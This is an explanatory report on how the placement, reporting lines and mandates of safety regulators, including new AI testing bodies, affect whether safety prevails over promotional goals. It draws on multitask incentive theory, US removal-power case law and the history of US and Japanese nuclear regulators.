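# Where AI safety regulators sit within government and how placement affects their priority

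## What placement, reporting lines and mandates are

A safety regulator is a public body that sets or enforces rules to keep an industry from harming people, or that inspects and tests the industry's products. Governments have long run such bodies for railways, aircraft, reactors and oil rigs, and since 2023 they have set up similar ones for artificial intelligence. Much of the AI bodies' work is pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before its developer offers it to users. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

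Some regulators sit inside a ministry that also wants the industry to grow, others are standalone bodies, and a few report to a president or prime minister. Placement matters most when safety conflicts with another government goal. That goal may be promotional (making an industry grow, innovate or compete) or infrastructural (building, running or earning revenue from physical systems such as track, airspace, oil leases or data centres). AI regulators are new, so most evidence on how these conflicts end comes from older industries.

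### Three levers

A regulator's placement is the department, agency or office it belongs to, or its position outside all of them. The body it belongs to is called the host department and usually controls its budget and staff. The reporting line is the chain of officials the regulator's head answers to, by law or in practice. The statutory mandate is the set of tasks and aims the law gives the regulator, including any order of priority among them. Some regulators have a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety, as the US Federal Aviation Administration long had.

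Suppose a ferry inspectorate has forty staff. Its placement is within a transport ministry that also owns the national ferry company. Its reporting line runs to the prime minister's office, where its chief has answered by custom since a sinking ten years ago. Its mandate, set by law, is to prevent deaths at sea. Each of these could change while the others stayed the same.

Placement, reporting lines and mandates can each change separately. Parliament could change the inspectors' placement by moving them to the labour ministry, which would then pay them and approve their hiring, while their chief still answered to the prime minister's office under the same law. The reporting line could change if the prime minister lost interest and the chief began taking hard decisions to the deputy minister for ferry traffic instead. The inspectors would stay where they are and the law would be the same,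 but a request to hold a ship in port in July would go to the person responsible for filling it. Parliament could also change only the mandate, by adding "and supporting growth in passenger traffic" to the law. A ferry company would then have a new legal argument against the inspector.

In practice, governments also change placement, reporting lines and mandates separately. The US AI testing centre, for example, has a new reporting line but is still in the Commerce Department. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) likewise assesses an institution's mandate, authority, staff, funding and independence separately. It assesses documents, and warns that a good score is not evidence that a policy worked. The same caution applies to independence, because a regulator can have formal independence without actual independence, or the reverse. Formal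 independence is protection in law, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal or separate funding, while actual independence is how freely the regulator makes decisions in practice.

### The usual forms

The simplest form is a unit inside a department. It has no legal existence of its own, and a minister can usually rename, merge or shrink it without asking the legislature. An executive agency, in the British sense, has its own chief executive, accounts and targets but remains legally part of a department. American lawyers use the same term for any agency under the president's direct control. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, is an executive agency of the Department for Transport. An arm's-length body, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, has a separate legal identity. Ministers typically appoint its board and set its grant, but they do not direct its individual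 decisions.

A multi-member commission is led by a board rather than a single head. A single head will probably share the views of the president who chose them, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014), while a board allows for other views. Congress often staggers members' terms so that the seats do not all fall vacant together, and often bars either party from holding more than a bare majority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

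Some industries pay for their own regulator, which a public body supervises. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for example, oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by fees they pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. A regulator of this type does not need to ask the legislature for money, but its funding comes from the firms it inspects.

Finally, a regulator, or at least the people who direct it, may work in the office of the head of government. Staff there generally see their job as serving the president or prime minister, and they rarely have fixed terms. Their offices are often short-lived too. More than fifty units were part of the Executive Office of the President at some point between 1939 and 2012, most for only one or two administrations.

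### Five channels

A regulator's position within government affects decisions through five channels, of which money is the least visible. Whoever sets the budget can weaken a regulator without overruling it. For example, a host department that wants money for its own projects can leave inspectors' posts vacant.

Whoever can appoint and dismiss the regulator's head also has influence over its decisions, mostly because a head who could lose the job over a single decision will consider that before making it.

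Clearance is the power to approve a rule, a report or testimony before it goes out. Delaying a draft until the product has shipped has much the same result as refusing it.

Who sees information first matters for a similar reason. If a test result reaches a ministry's growth team a week before anyone else, the team has a week to prepare objections, ask for a retest or argue that the finding is too sensitive to publish.

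When the officials responsible for AI safety and those promoting AI sit in one department, the minister settles disputes between them, usually in private and while responsible for both aims. A dispute with an outside regulator has to go to the cabinet, the courts or the legislature, which is slower and more public. It also matters who controls the regulator's lawyers. Most US agencies depend on the Justice Department to represent them in court, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Attorney General may choose when to file a claim or defend an agency's policy.

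Different people can control different channels. If the ferry inspectors move to the labour ministry, the prime minister's office may still settle their disputes while the ministry sets their budget. Their chief could then win every dispute but lack the money to employ enough inspectors.

### What it means for safety to have priority

Safety has priority when it prevails in a conflict and the government or the industry has to give something up. Declarations of priority are easy to make, so events are better evidence. For example, a company may delay a launch because the regulator asked it to, or the regulator may publish a finding that embarrasses its host department, keep its budget in a year when the host cuts elsewhere, or issue a rule over the promoting side's objections.

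All of these signs can mislead. Companies also delay launches for commercial reasons. A rule may appear only after the promoting side has weakened it, so it helps to compare the first draft with the final text. Some conflicts leave no record because a regulator's chief expects to lose and never asks, and these are the hardest to count. A regulator with no recorded defeats may therefore be strong or may have stopped trying. A regulator can also win when it is wrong, as when an inspector holds a sound ship in port.

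The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which sets safety standards for consumer goods, shows how hard such events are to interpret. In 2025 its members voted 3–2, along party lines, to publish proposed standards for lithium-ion batteries in small products. Measured by rules issued, this was a gain for safety. President Trump then dismissed three commissioners before their terms ended, FindLaw reported, leaving only the two Republicans. The public radio station WFAE (2025) reported in July that the Supreme Court had let the dismissals stand. It is unclear whether the battery vote led to the dismissals, because the White House gave no reason, all three were Biden appointees, and the president was dismissing members of many other commissions at the time.

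### Independent agencies in US law

Datla and Revesz explain in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies* (2013) that American lawyers generally define an independent agency solely by limits on the president's power to dismiss its head. The president may dismiss the head only "for cause", which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance and does not include disagreement over policy.

That protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without alleging any such cause. The Supreme Court ruled for Humphrey's estate, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president had no constitutional right to control it by dismissing commissioners. The justices added that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon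 to maintain an attitude of independence".

Congress and earlier presidents gave independent agencies other protections, in varying combinations. One was an exemption from White House review of their rules. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that this exemption came from an executive order, not a statute. A president could therefore end it with a new order, and President Trump did so on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks, the part of its work that most resembles safety regulation.

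In March 2025 the president removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. He argued that the FTC uses this power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. Under that reasoning, a safety regulator that can write binding rules or punish violations would be hard to distinguish from the FTC.

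| Channel | Protections that some independent agencies had | Position after the 2025 order and the 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Sending the budget request to Congress directly, or at the same time as to the White House budget office | The budget office may adjust the release of funds, activity by activity, to fit the president's priorities, within the law |
| Appointment and dismissal | Dismissal only for cause; often staggered terms and party balance | Dismissal at will for FTC commissioners, and probably for the heads of similar commissions |
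| Clearance | No White House review of rules; for a few agencies, free testimony to Congress | White House review of all significant rules, proposed and final, and clearance of strategic plans |
| First sight of information | No standard protection | A White House liaison in each agency, and regular consultation with the president's budget and policy staff |
| Disputes | Going to court without the Justice Department | The legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General bind agency staff |

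The one firm exception is the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, a 5–4 majority held that its governors keep their for-cause protection, because the Reserve descends from the early national banks, whose independence dates from the founding generation. Few safety regulators could claim similar origins. The Reserve was still the only exception a week later, when the Congressional Research Service published *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

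The Supreme Court left open whether specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court keep their for-cause removal protection. It also repeated an older distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. A body that investigates accidents or tests products but issues no orders might therefore keep its protection, though no majority has held so. Protection for officials whom an agency head appoints is also in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and the Court's reasoning may even extend to the job protections of ordinary civil servants.

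The president's new power over independent agencies clearly extends to safety regulators. Justice Sotomayor's dissent listed nuclear energy, workplaces, consumer products and chemical hazards as fields that Congress had kept at a distance from partisan politics. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies the dissent names as exposed, and Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, reported critics' fears for the same commission.

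The ruling changed the reporting line, but Congress still controls placement and mandate. It can reorganise an agency, take back its powers or reorder its aims. It can also require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or to reach a supermajority that needs a vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. This is a serious drawback for a safety regulator, because a rule that blocks a president from weakening a standard can also block the commission from issuing one.

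### Distance and closeness

The justices also disagreed about what distance from the president achieves. The dissenters argued that some decisions should rest on expertise and not on who has the president's favour. Roberts replied that cutting an agency off from the president does not cut it off from politics, and often just makes it more obedient to Congress. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in *Trump v. Slaughter*, pointed to Humphrey himself, a party loyalist who came to the FTC with ties to lumber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Protection from the president did nothing to address those ties. A regulator can be far from the president's control and still suffer from regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

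A regulator separate from the part of government that promotes an industry can at least reach a finding without consulting the promoters first, but it may have few allies when ministers set budgets. A regulator close to the head of government may get staff, funds and a quick answer when it wants a launch stopped, but only while that person cares about the subject. We have to look at the records of particular regulators to see which of these effects is larger when a reactor, a railway timetable or a new AI model is awaiting approval.

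## How a second goal can crowd out safety, in theory and in comparisons across agencies

A regulator with two jobs may neglect safety even if its staff are honest and its minister wants both jobs done. Economists trace this to differences in how easily outsiders can see each job's results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model.

### The multitask model

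In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer (the "principal") hires someone (the "agent") to do several tasks but cannot watch the work. The employer sees only a rough measure of each result and can pay more when a measure goes up. One of their examples is a teacher, who can spend time on basic skills, which standardised tests measure, or on curiosity and good writing, which the tests mostly don't. Critics of paying teachers by test scores expect teachers to raise the scores partly by spending less time on everything else.

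Write t₁ and t₂ for the effort that goes into two tasks, and a₁ and a₂ for the extra pay that one more unit of effort brings in each. Suppose an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so the agent's cost C depends only on total effort. An agent who does some of both tasks must then be in this position:

a₁ = a₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

C′ is the cost to the agent of one more unit of effort. If a₁ were larger than a₂, the agent would gain by moving time from the second task to the first, and would keep doing so until the second task got none. If nobody can measure the second task, its reward a₂ is zero, and the employer can get both tasks done only by setting a₁ to zero as well.

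Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the whole job is worthless without it. A fixed wage would be useless if people worked only for bonuses, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without bonuses and, up to that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks.

The result depends on whether the tasks compete. In a more general version, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task makes the other harder, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger,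 because rewarding the measured task also increases work on the other. For a regulator, how strongly to reward licensing depends in large part on whether licensing a reactor teaches the staff how to inspect it or only takes time away from inspection.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how to divide many small tasks between two equally able people. They find that one person should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should get those that are hardest to measure. The employer can then offer the first person strong rewards without drawing effort away from the second person's work. This is the theory's closest argument for separating safety from promotion, but this part of the model leaves out any benefit from having the same people do related tasks.

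### An illustrative agency

Imagine an agency with 100 staff that oversees chemical plants (all the numbers here are invented). Fifty of them issue two licences each per month, and the ministry publishes the total. The other fifty inspect plants. With that many inspectors, the chance of a serious accident is 10% a year, or about one accident a decade.

The director moves twenty inspectors to licensing. The agency now issues 140 licences a month instead of 100, and the minister can announce the increase within weeks. Suppose the risk of an accident rises to 15% a year. The chance of getting through a four-year term without one falls from 66% to 52%, so the minister will probably still leave office with more licences and no accident. An auditor with only the accident record would need two or three centuries of data to tell the two rates apart with the usual statistical confidence.

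If the agency's budget grows with licences issued but not with accidents prevented, the director gains by moving the other thirty inspectors too. A conscientious director would stop well short of that, but the pressure would always be in that direction. The ministry could start rewarding inspections, but an inspector can make two hurried visits in the time one thorough visit takes. It could also stop tying the budget to licences and tell the director to keep fifty inspectors, which is the equivalent of a fixed wage. The agency would then issue fewer licences, and the minister would have to accept that every month.

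### How agencies choose among their goals

Congress cannot pay agencies bonuses, but it can hold unpleasant hearings, change their budgets and widen or narrow their jurisdiction, and the president can dismiss appointees or block rules. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) argues that these blunter incentives have much the same effect as paying workers by the piece. In Biber's account, agencies underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen without regulatory capture, even when the agency wants exactly what Congress wants, if Congress cannot be sure of that and has to judge the agency by the results it can see.

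Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which must provide timber, grazing and recreation while protecting water and wildlife. Many observers say it put timber first. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulation, notes that a clear priority helped rangers in scattered, isolated posts make consistent decisions, but the agency's other goals suffered.

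Ranking an agency's goals in its statute only partly settles how the agency should trade them off. Congress put conservation ahead of visitors' enjoyment in the national parks, but the Park Service still has to decide how many roads and car parks are too many. Under a law that puts safety first, a regulator similarly has to decide how much risk to accept, because no regulator can reduce every risk to zero.

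Agencies could in principle solve the problem by finding better measures. Biber doubts that they often will, partly because some goals are hard to measure (rare animals, for example, are hard to find) and partly because an agency recruits people who believe in its main goal and have little interest in measuring anything else. Safety regulators may be better off than wildlife managers, because near misses and worn parts are far more common than disasters, and a regulator can count them to show the results of its work.

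One safety goal can also crowd out another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority had to keep banks sound and also protect their customers. Bank failures were rare, while mis-selling was constantly in the news, and pressure from politicians and the media led the Authority to put substantial resources into the treatment of customers. Israel's bank supervisors had the same two tasks and faced similar pressure, but they saw themselves as guardians of bank soundness and resisted it. Carrigan and Poole, who report this comparison by Sharon Gilad, say the difference left Britain more exposed to the crisis. Neither body was promoting an industry, so removing a promotional goal would not have solved the problem.

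One remedy, described by DeShazo and Freeman (2005) in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, is for agencies to take part in each other's decisions so that certain goals aren't neglected. As Biber explains this model, the second agency's comments have little or no legal force. They work by persuading, by causing political trouble and by giving Congress information that the first agency had no reason to collect.

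Biber contrasts this with a stronger model, in which the second agency can block the first. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing something that might harm a listed species, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. The White House budget office has similar power over other agencies' rules. Stronger checks require more lawsuits or more time from the president's staff. This limits their use, since Congress and presidents delegate work to agencies largely because they have no time to do it themselves.

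### Do regulators with other tasks perform worse?

The best statistical evidence is from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation that became a book in 2017. Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies using scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which White House budget examiners used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. For each agency, he averaged only the part of the grade that measured whether programmes had met their goals, giving more weight to larger programmes.

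| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators with no other programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| Agencies that do not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulators that also run other programmes | 38 | 47.9 |

The regulators with other programmes scored 9 points below the rest. After Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies only with others in their own department. Most other combinations of work, such as research alongside grants, were not clearly linked to lower scores.

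This looks like strong support for separation, but regulators with other programmes did about equally badly at both kinds of work, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. That fits poorly with the idea that the second goal crowds out safety. If promotion or revenue collection had been taking effort from regulation, the other programmes should have scored higher than the regulatory ones.

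Carrigan also examined whether confusion about goals could explain the gap instead. In federal staff surveys, 29% of employees at the mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against 32% elsewhere. Confusion accounts for part of the gap, but a large part remains. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), puts more weight on conflict. It finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms, as when an inspector's colleagues are trying to help the company being inspected.

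The data also have limits that matter for safety. The examiners graded programmes against their own goals, so a regulator that had lowered its ambitions could still score well. The mixed group includes the tax service and the managers of wildlife refuges, whose other work has little to do with promoting an industry. Only eleven agencies were purely regulators. The grades also favoured agencies with a conservative reputation. Moving from roughly the Labor Department's position to the Interior Department's was associated with a gain of about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing tasks. Carrigan adjusted for this, but it still raises some doubt about the examiners' impartiality.

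In the comparison, agencies with a second job tend to have worse results, but this cannot establish that promotional goals in particular make regulators less strict.

### Legal independence and real independence

Separation helps only if the separate regulator makes its own decisions. Most research on this concerns central banks, because inflation gives economists a clear outcome to study. Carrigan and Poole report findings that give reason for caution about relying on legal protections. In developing countries, how often the central bank's head was replaced indicated independence better than the law did. Another study traced actual independence mainly to a financial industry that disliked inflation. In richer countries, low inflation often came before the laws that were supposed to produce it.

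A similar pattern among safety regulators would be easy to misread. A country where the public already cares about railway accidents is more likely to give its railway inspectors legal protection, so people may credit the law with results that public opinion produced.

Studies of regulators are fewer, and they lack an agreed measure of success. In 2005, Fabrizio Gilardi compared regulators' formal independence across 17 countries and seven sectors. He found less of it in countries with more "veto players", meaning people or institutions whose agreement is needed to change policy. One possible reason is that a government has less need to protect a regulator's decisions by law if it cannot easily overturn them. In 2013, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop examined the link between formal and actual independence. Carrigan and Poole cite them and Gilardi for the view that veto players and respect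 for the rule of law also affect how freely a regulator acts.

There is some evidence that independence changes decisions. Mattia Guidi found in 2011 that, among competition authorities in the European Union, the more independent ones investigated and punished more cases. Appointments can also change decisions. When President Reagan made a pro-industry lawyer general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, the commission's lawsuits fell almost at once, even though the staff culture was firmly against him, and they rose again when he left.

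The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argues that limits on moving between agencies can protect a regulator better than the usual legal provisions. An inspector who hopes for a job in the ministry's growth division has a reason to avoid antagonizing that division, even if the statute guarantees the regulator's independence.

### The case against separation

The most serious objection to separation is that a regulator can lose expertise. In 2010 Congress considered removing bank supervision from the Federal Reserve. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, argued that supervision and monetary policy improved each other, since examining banks produced information the central bank needed and its economists understood risks that examiners might miss. Critics replied that Lehman Brothers had hidden its debts even while officials were on site, and that a central bank might go easy on struggling banks to conceal its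 own mistakes. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve and created a vice chair to take charge of it. Separating a safety regulator carries the same risk when only a few dozen people in a country understand a new technology and most of them work for its promoters.

Separating goals between agencies also makes coordination harder. Two agencies may collect the same data twice, give firms contradictory instructions and fight over who decides. The United States created the Minerals Management Service, its former offshore oil regulator, partly to end such disputes between two older agencies. Carrigan and Poole point to joint rules and written agreements between agencies as a way to recover some of what separation loses. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examines these tools. Some scholars welcome a little duplication, because one agency may catch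 what the other misses.

Separation also leaves the conflict between safety and growth unresolved, and the cabinet may have to settle it. A senior minister may argue there for building, citing jobs and tax revenue, while the regulator's head may not be present. Moving the regulator to another ministry may not help much either, since almost every ministry has some goal that competes with regulation.

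A small separate body is also easy to ignore. Politicians may give little money to an agency that does not report to them, as some scholars say happened to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from industry can fill the gap, and Carrigan and Poole find little systematic evidence that such fees make a regulator lenient toward the firms that pay them. Separation also adds overheads. If the fifty inspectors in the illustrative agency left to form their own, they would need lawyers, accountants and a payroll office, and would probably have to give up some of the fifty posts to pay for them.

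A government can instead separate the two tasks inside one agency by giving them different chiefs, different buildings or staff from different professions. This reduces confusion about goals, but it loses much of the contact that was the reason for keeping the tasks together, and the head of the agency is still responsible for both.

The objections about expertise and coordination are strong when promotion and safety regulation need the same specialists and data. They are much weaker when promotion means trade fairs and subsidies, which inspectors don't need for their work, so none of this shows that separation is a mistake in general.

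### Agencies usually split after disasters

Governments usually separate regulation from promotion only after a crisis. Carrigan's study begins with the financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima nuclear accident. After each, a government blamed the regulator's mix of duties and reorganised it. This timing makes the history hard to interpret, for several reasons.

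Combined regulators become well known when something goes wrong, and those that stay safe for decades don't prompt inquiries. The well-known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often the arrangement fails.

Quiet years also usually follow rare accidents, whatever the government does. At an illustrative rate of one accident a decade, there is a 59% chance of five accident-free years after any reform, even one that changes only the agency's name. Disasters also bring new money, stricter rules and frightened companies at about the same time as the new agency. If safety then improves, it is hard to tell how much separation contributed.

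Voters can see a new agency within months but may wait decades to find out whether it works, so a minister may reorganise a regulator when better inspections would have done more good.

The same habit affects Carrigan's statistics, but in the other direction. If governments break up the worst combined regulators, the remaining ones will make combined regulators look better than they are, and the true penalty may exceed 9.5 points. But governments may also give mixed duties to agencies whose work would be difficult under any arrangement, which would make the penalty look too large.

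### Predictions for the cases

Histories of individual regulators can help distinguish between these explanations, especially if they cover the period before an accident as well as after it.

1. If the multitask model is right, safety should lose most where the rival goal produces frequent figures, such as licences issued, revenue collected or trains on time. The loss should show up in the number of inspectors and the hours they spend on site, often years before an accident.
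2. If placement matters in itself, a regulator that leaves its host department should refuse, delay or shut down more than before, even while its money and legal powers stay the same.
3. If attention from people in power matters more, a regulator should grow stronger after an accident or under an interested leader and weaken again later, without having moved at all.
4. If confused goals are the main problem, promotion should also improve after a split. If only safety improves, crowding out is the better explanation.
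5. If the critics of separation are right, a newly separate regulator should lose specialists, wait longer for information, struggle for money or lose disputes in cabinet that it used to win inside the department.
6. If outside pressure can correct neglect, a second body that can investigate and publish should make a regulator stricter even if the regulator stays where it is.

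## Nuclear regulators separated from promoters in the United States and Japan

Nuclear power has a long record of regulation both before and after regulators were separated from the agencies that promoted it. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Japan took responsibility for reactor safety away from its industry ministry in 2012, after the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Both countries' regulators have since decided cases in which safety conflicted with building or running reactors, and in both countries the promoters have regained some influence.

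### One commission with two tasks

Congress created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to control and develop nuclear weapons. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the 1946 Act made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly, so there was no private industry to regulate. In 1954, Congress passed a second Act that let companies build reactors and told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The NRC's *History* says the AEC tried to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

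The two aims conflicted within two years. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that too little was known to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and withheld the report. In response, Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957 and required it to report publicly on applications for power reactors. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

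The Atomic Energy Commission later separated regulation from promotion internally, but the same five commissioners still headed both. In 1961 it put licensing under a Director of Regulation, apart from the general manager who ran development, and in 1963 it moved the two staffs into different buildings.

A dispute over emergency cooling tested this arrangement. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In late 1970 engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tried this on a small model. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the mock core, and most of the water ran out through the break. The model was crude, and a real reactor might have behaved differently, but the AEC had no full-scale test to compare it with. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim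 safety criteria and continued licensing reactors.

Some critics wanted a moratorium on licences and a shutdown of the eleven plants then running. Others went to court, arguing that the 1954 Act required "adequate protection" of the public and that the AEC therefore could not issue licences until it had shown that emergency cooling worked (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973). One of the AEC's licensing boards then said it lacked the information to approve new applications, and the AEC had to open a public hearing.

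The hearing began in January 1972 and lasted a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on it for the critics, record that AEC employees made up the board that took the evidence. The participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, all four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group from Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided the alliance's technical expertise. Its members had expected no support from inside the industry, and according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), they were astonished to find that staff at the AEC's own laboratories in Tennessee and Idaho held views close to theirs and far from the AEC's official position.

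In December 1973 the AEC lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The critics had won a stricter limit but not a halt to licensing. The dispute also weakens the argument that regulation and promotion should stay together because a combined agency keeps its experts. The AEC had the experts, but it took outsiders and a public hearing to bring many of their doubts into the open.

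### The 1974 split and Three Mile Island

By 1973 the AEC itself was asking Congress to separate regulation from promotion by law. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing and regulation to the NRC, a five-member commission outside any department. Reactor development went to a second agency, led by a single administrator. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC attributes the split to widespread criticism that the AEC's dual mandate was a conflict of interest. But much of the NRC's staff and most of its rules came from the AEC.

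In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. It found evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced how the NRC worked, four years after the agency was separated from the AEC. The commission thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

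The inquiry recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will, rather than giving the NRC more distance from politicians. It thought the NRC was too badly managed to pursue safety effectively. In 1980 *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a report by the congressional auditor, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also blamed weak leadership for the NRC's performance, which it called slow, indecisive and cautious. It found that the NRC relied too heavily on the AEC's policies. The report said a single administrator would solve the leadership problem but could bring abrupt changes of policy whenever the administrator changed. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more power.

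The NRC could refuse applications. In January 2022 it rejected one from Oklo, a Californian company that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, because Oklo had not supplied enough safety information. Supporters of the NRC thought it was doing its job as a safety regulator, while those who wanted more reactors saw the decision as another delay. By then, the advocates of more reactors had allies in both parties.

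### A change to the mission statement

For decades the NRC's mission, as quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, was to license and regulate nuclear materials to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", promote the common defence and protect the environment. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, gave the NRC a year to add to its mission statement that it would license and regulate efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

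This is close to what the AEC had tried to do in the 1950s. It is weaker than a dual mandate, because the NRC does not have to sell reactors or pay for them. Congress also required the new mission to remain consistent with the earlier nuclear laws, including their standard of adequate protection, according to the clause reproduced by the blogger Devanney. The word "unnecessarily" creates a difficulty, because an applicant can now argue that a safety requirement is unnecessary, and Congress did not define how much risk reduction makes one necessary.

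The commissioners went a little further than the Act required. Under the mission statement that the NRC (2025) announced on 24 January 2025, it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The word "enabling" did not come from the Trump administration, which had taken office four days before the announcement. Matthew Marzano, one of the commission's Democrats, had written of the NRC's "vital role" in enabling nuclear use a week earlier, in *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0083* (Marzano, 2025).

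### The May 2025 order

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and directed the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months. Under the new rules, the NRC would have to make a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months and on keeping an existing one running within a year. The NRC could still meet these deadlines by refusing an application.

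How the order enforces the deadlines matters more. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, and Trump told it to cap those fees so that a late review would cost the agency money. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the cap strongly rewards meeting deadlines, the task that is easiest to measure.

Trump also ordered staff cuts at the NRC, though some functions, including new reactor licensing, could grow. He told the agency to shrink its advisory committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law allows and to reconsider its approach to radiation, which assumes that any dose does some harm in proportion to its size and therefore requires exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC also had to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense departments had already tested, and its review would leave out risks those departments had already addressed.

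### The harm of reactors not built

The order contains a serious argument against a regulator that considers only safety. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have started commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks without regard to the downsides. Other sources of power also do harm, for example through air pollution, and a regulator responsible only for reactor accidents has no reason to take that harm into account.

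A hypothetical example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose an extra year of review cuts a reactor's lifetime chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and that such an accident would kill 2,000 people. The extra year then saves one life on average. If a coal plant that kills twenty people a year runs in the reactor's place during that year, the review leads to nineteen more deaths than it prevents.

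The argument holds only if regulatory review is what delays the reactor. If a company is still waiting for finance, an extra year of review causes no additional deaths. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing for the shortage of new American reactors. The count of 133 against two cannot show who is right, because electricity markets changed over the same decades. A serious accident can also shut down reactors that were not involved in it. Japan had closed its whole fleet by May 2012 and burned imported fuel instead, so reformers who worry about idle reactors also have a reason to want strict regulation.

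Congress could also weigh these harms itself. "Adequate protection" already permits some risk, and Congress could set a numerical limit on it. Elected politicians would then make the trade-off once, in public. Telling the regulator to consider the benefits of nuclear power leaves its staff to make the trade-off again in every case, under whatever pressure they face at the time.

### Control of the commission

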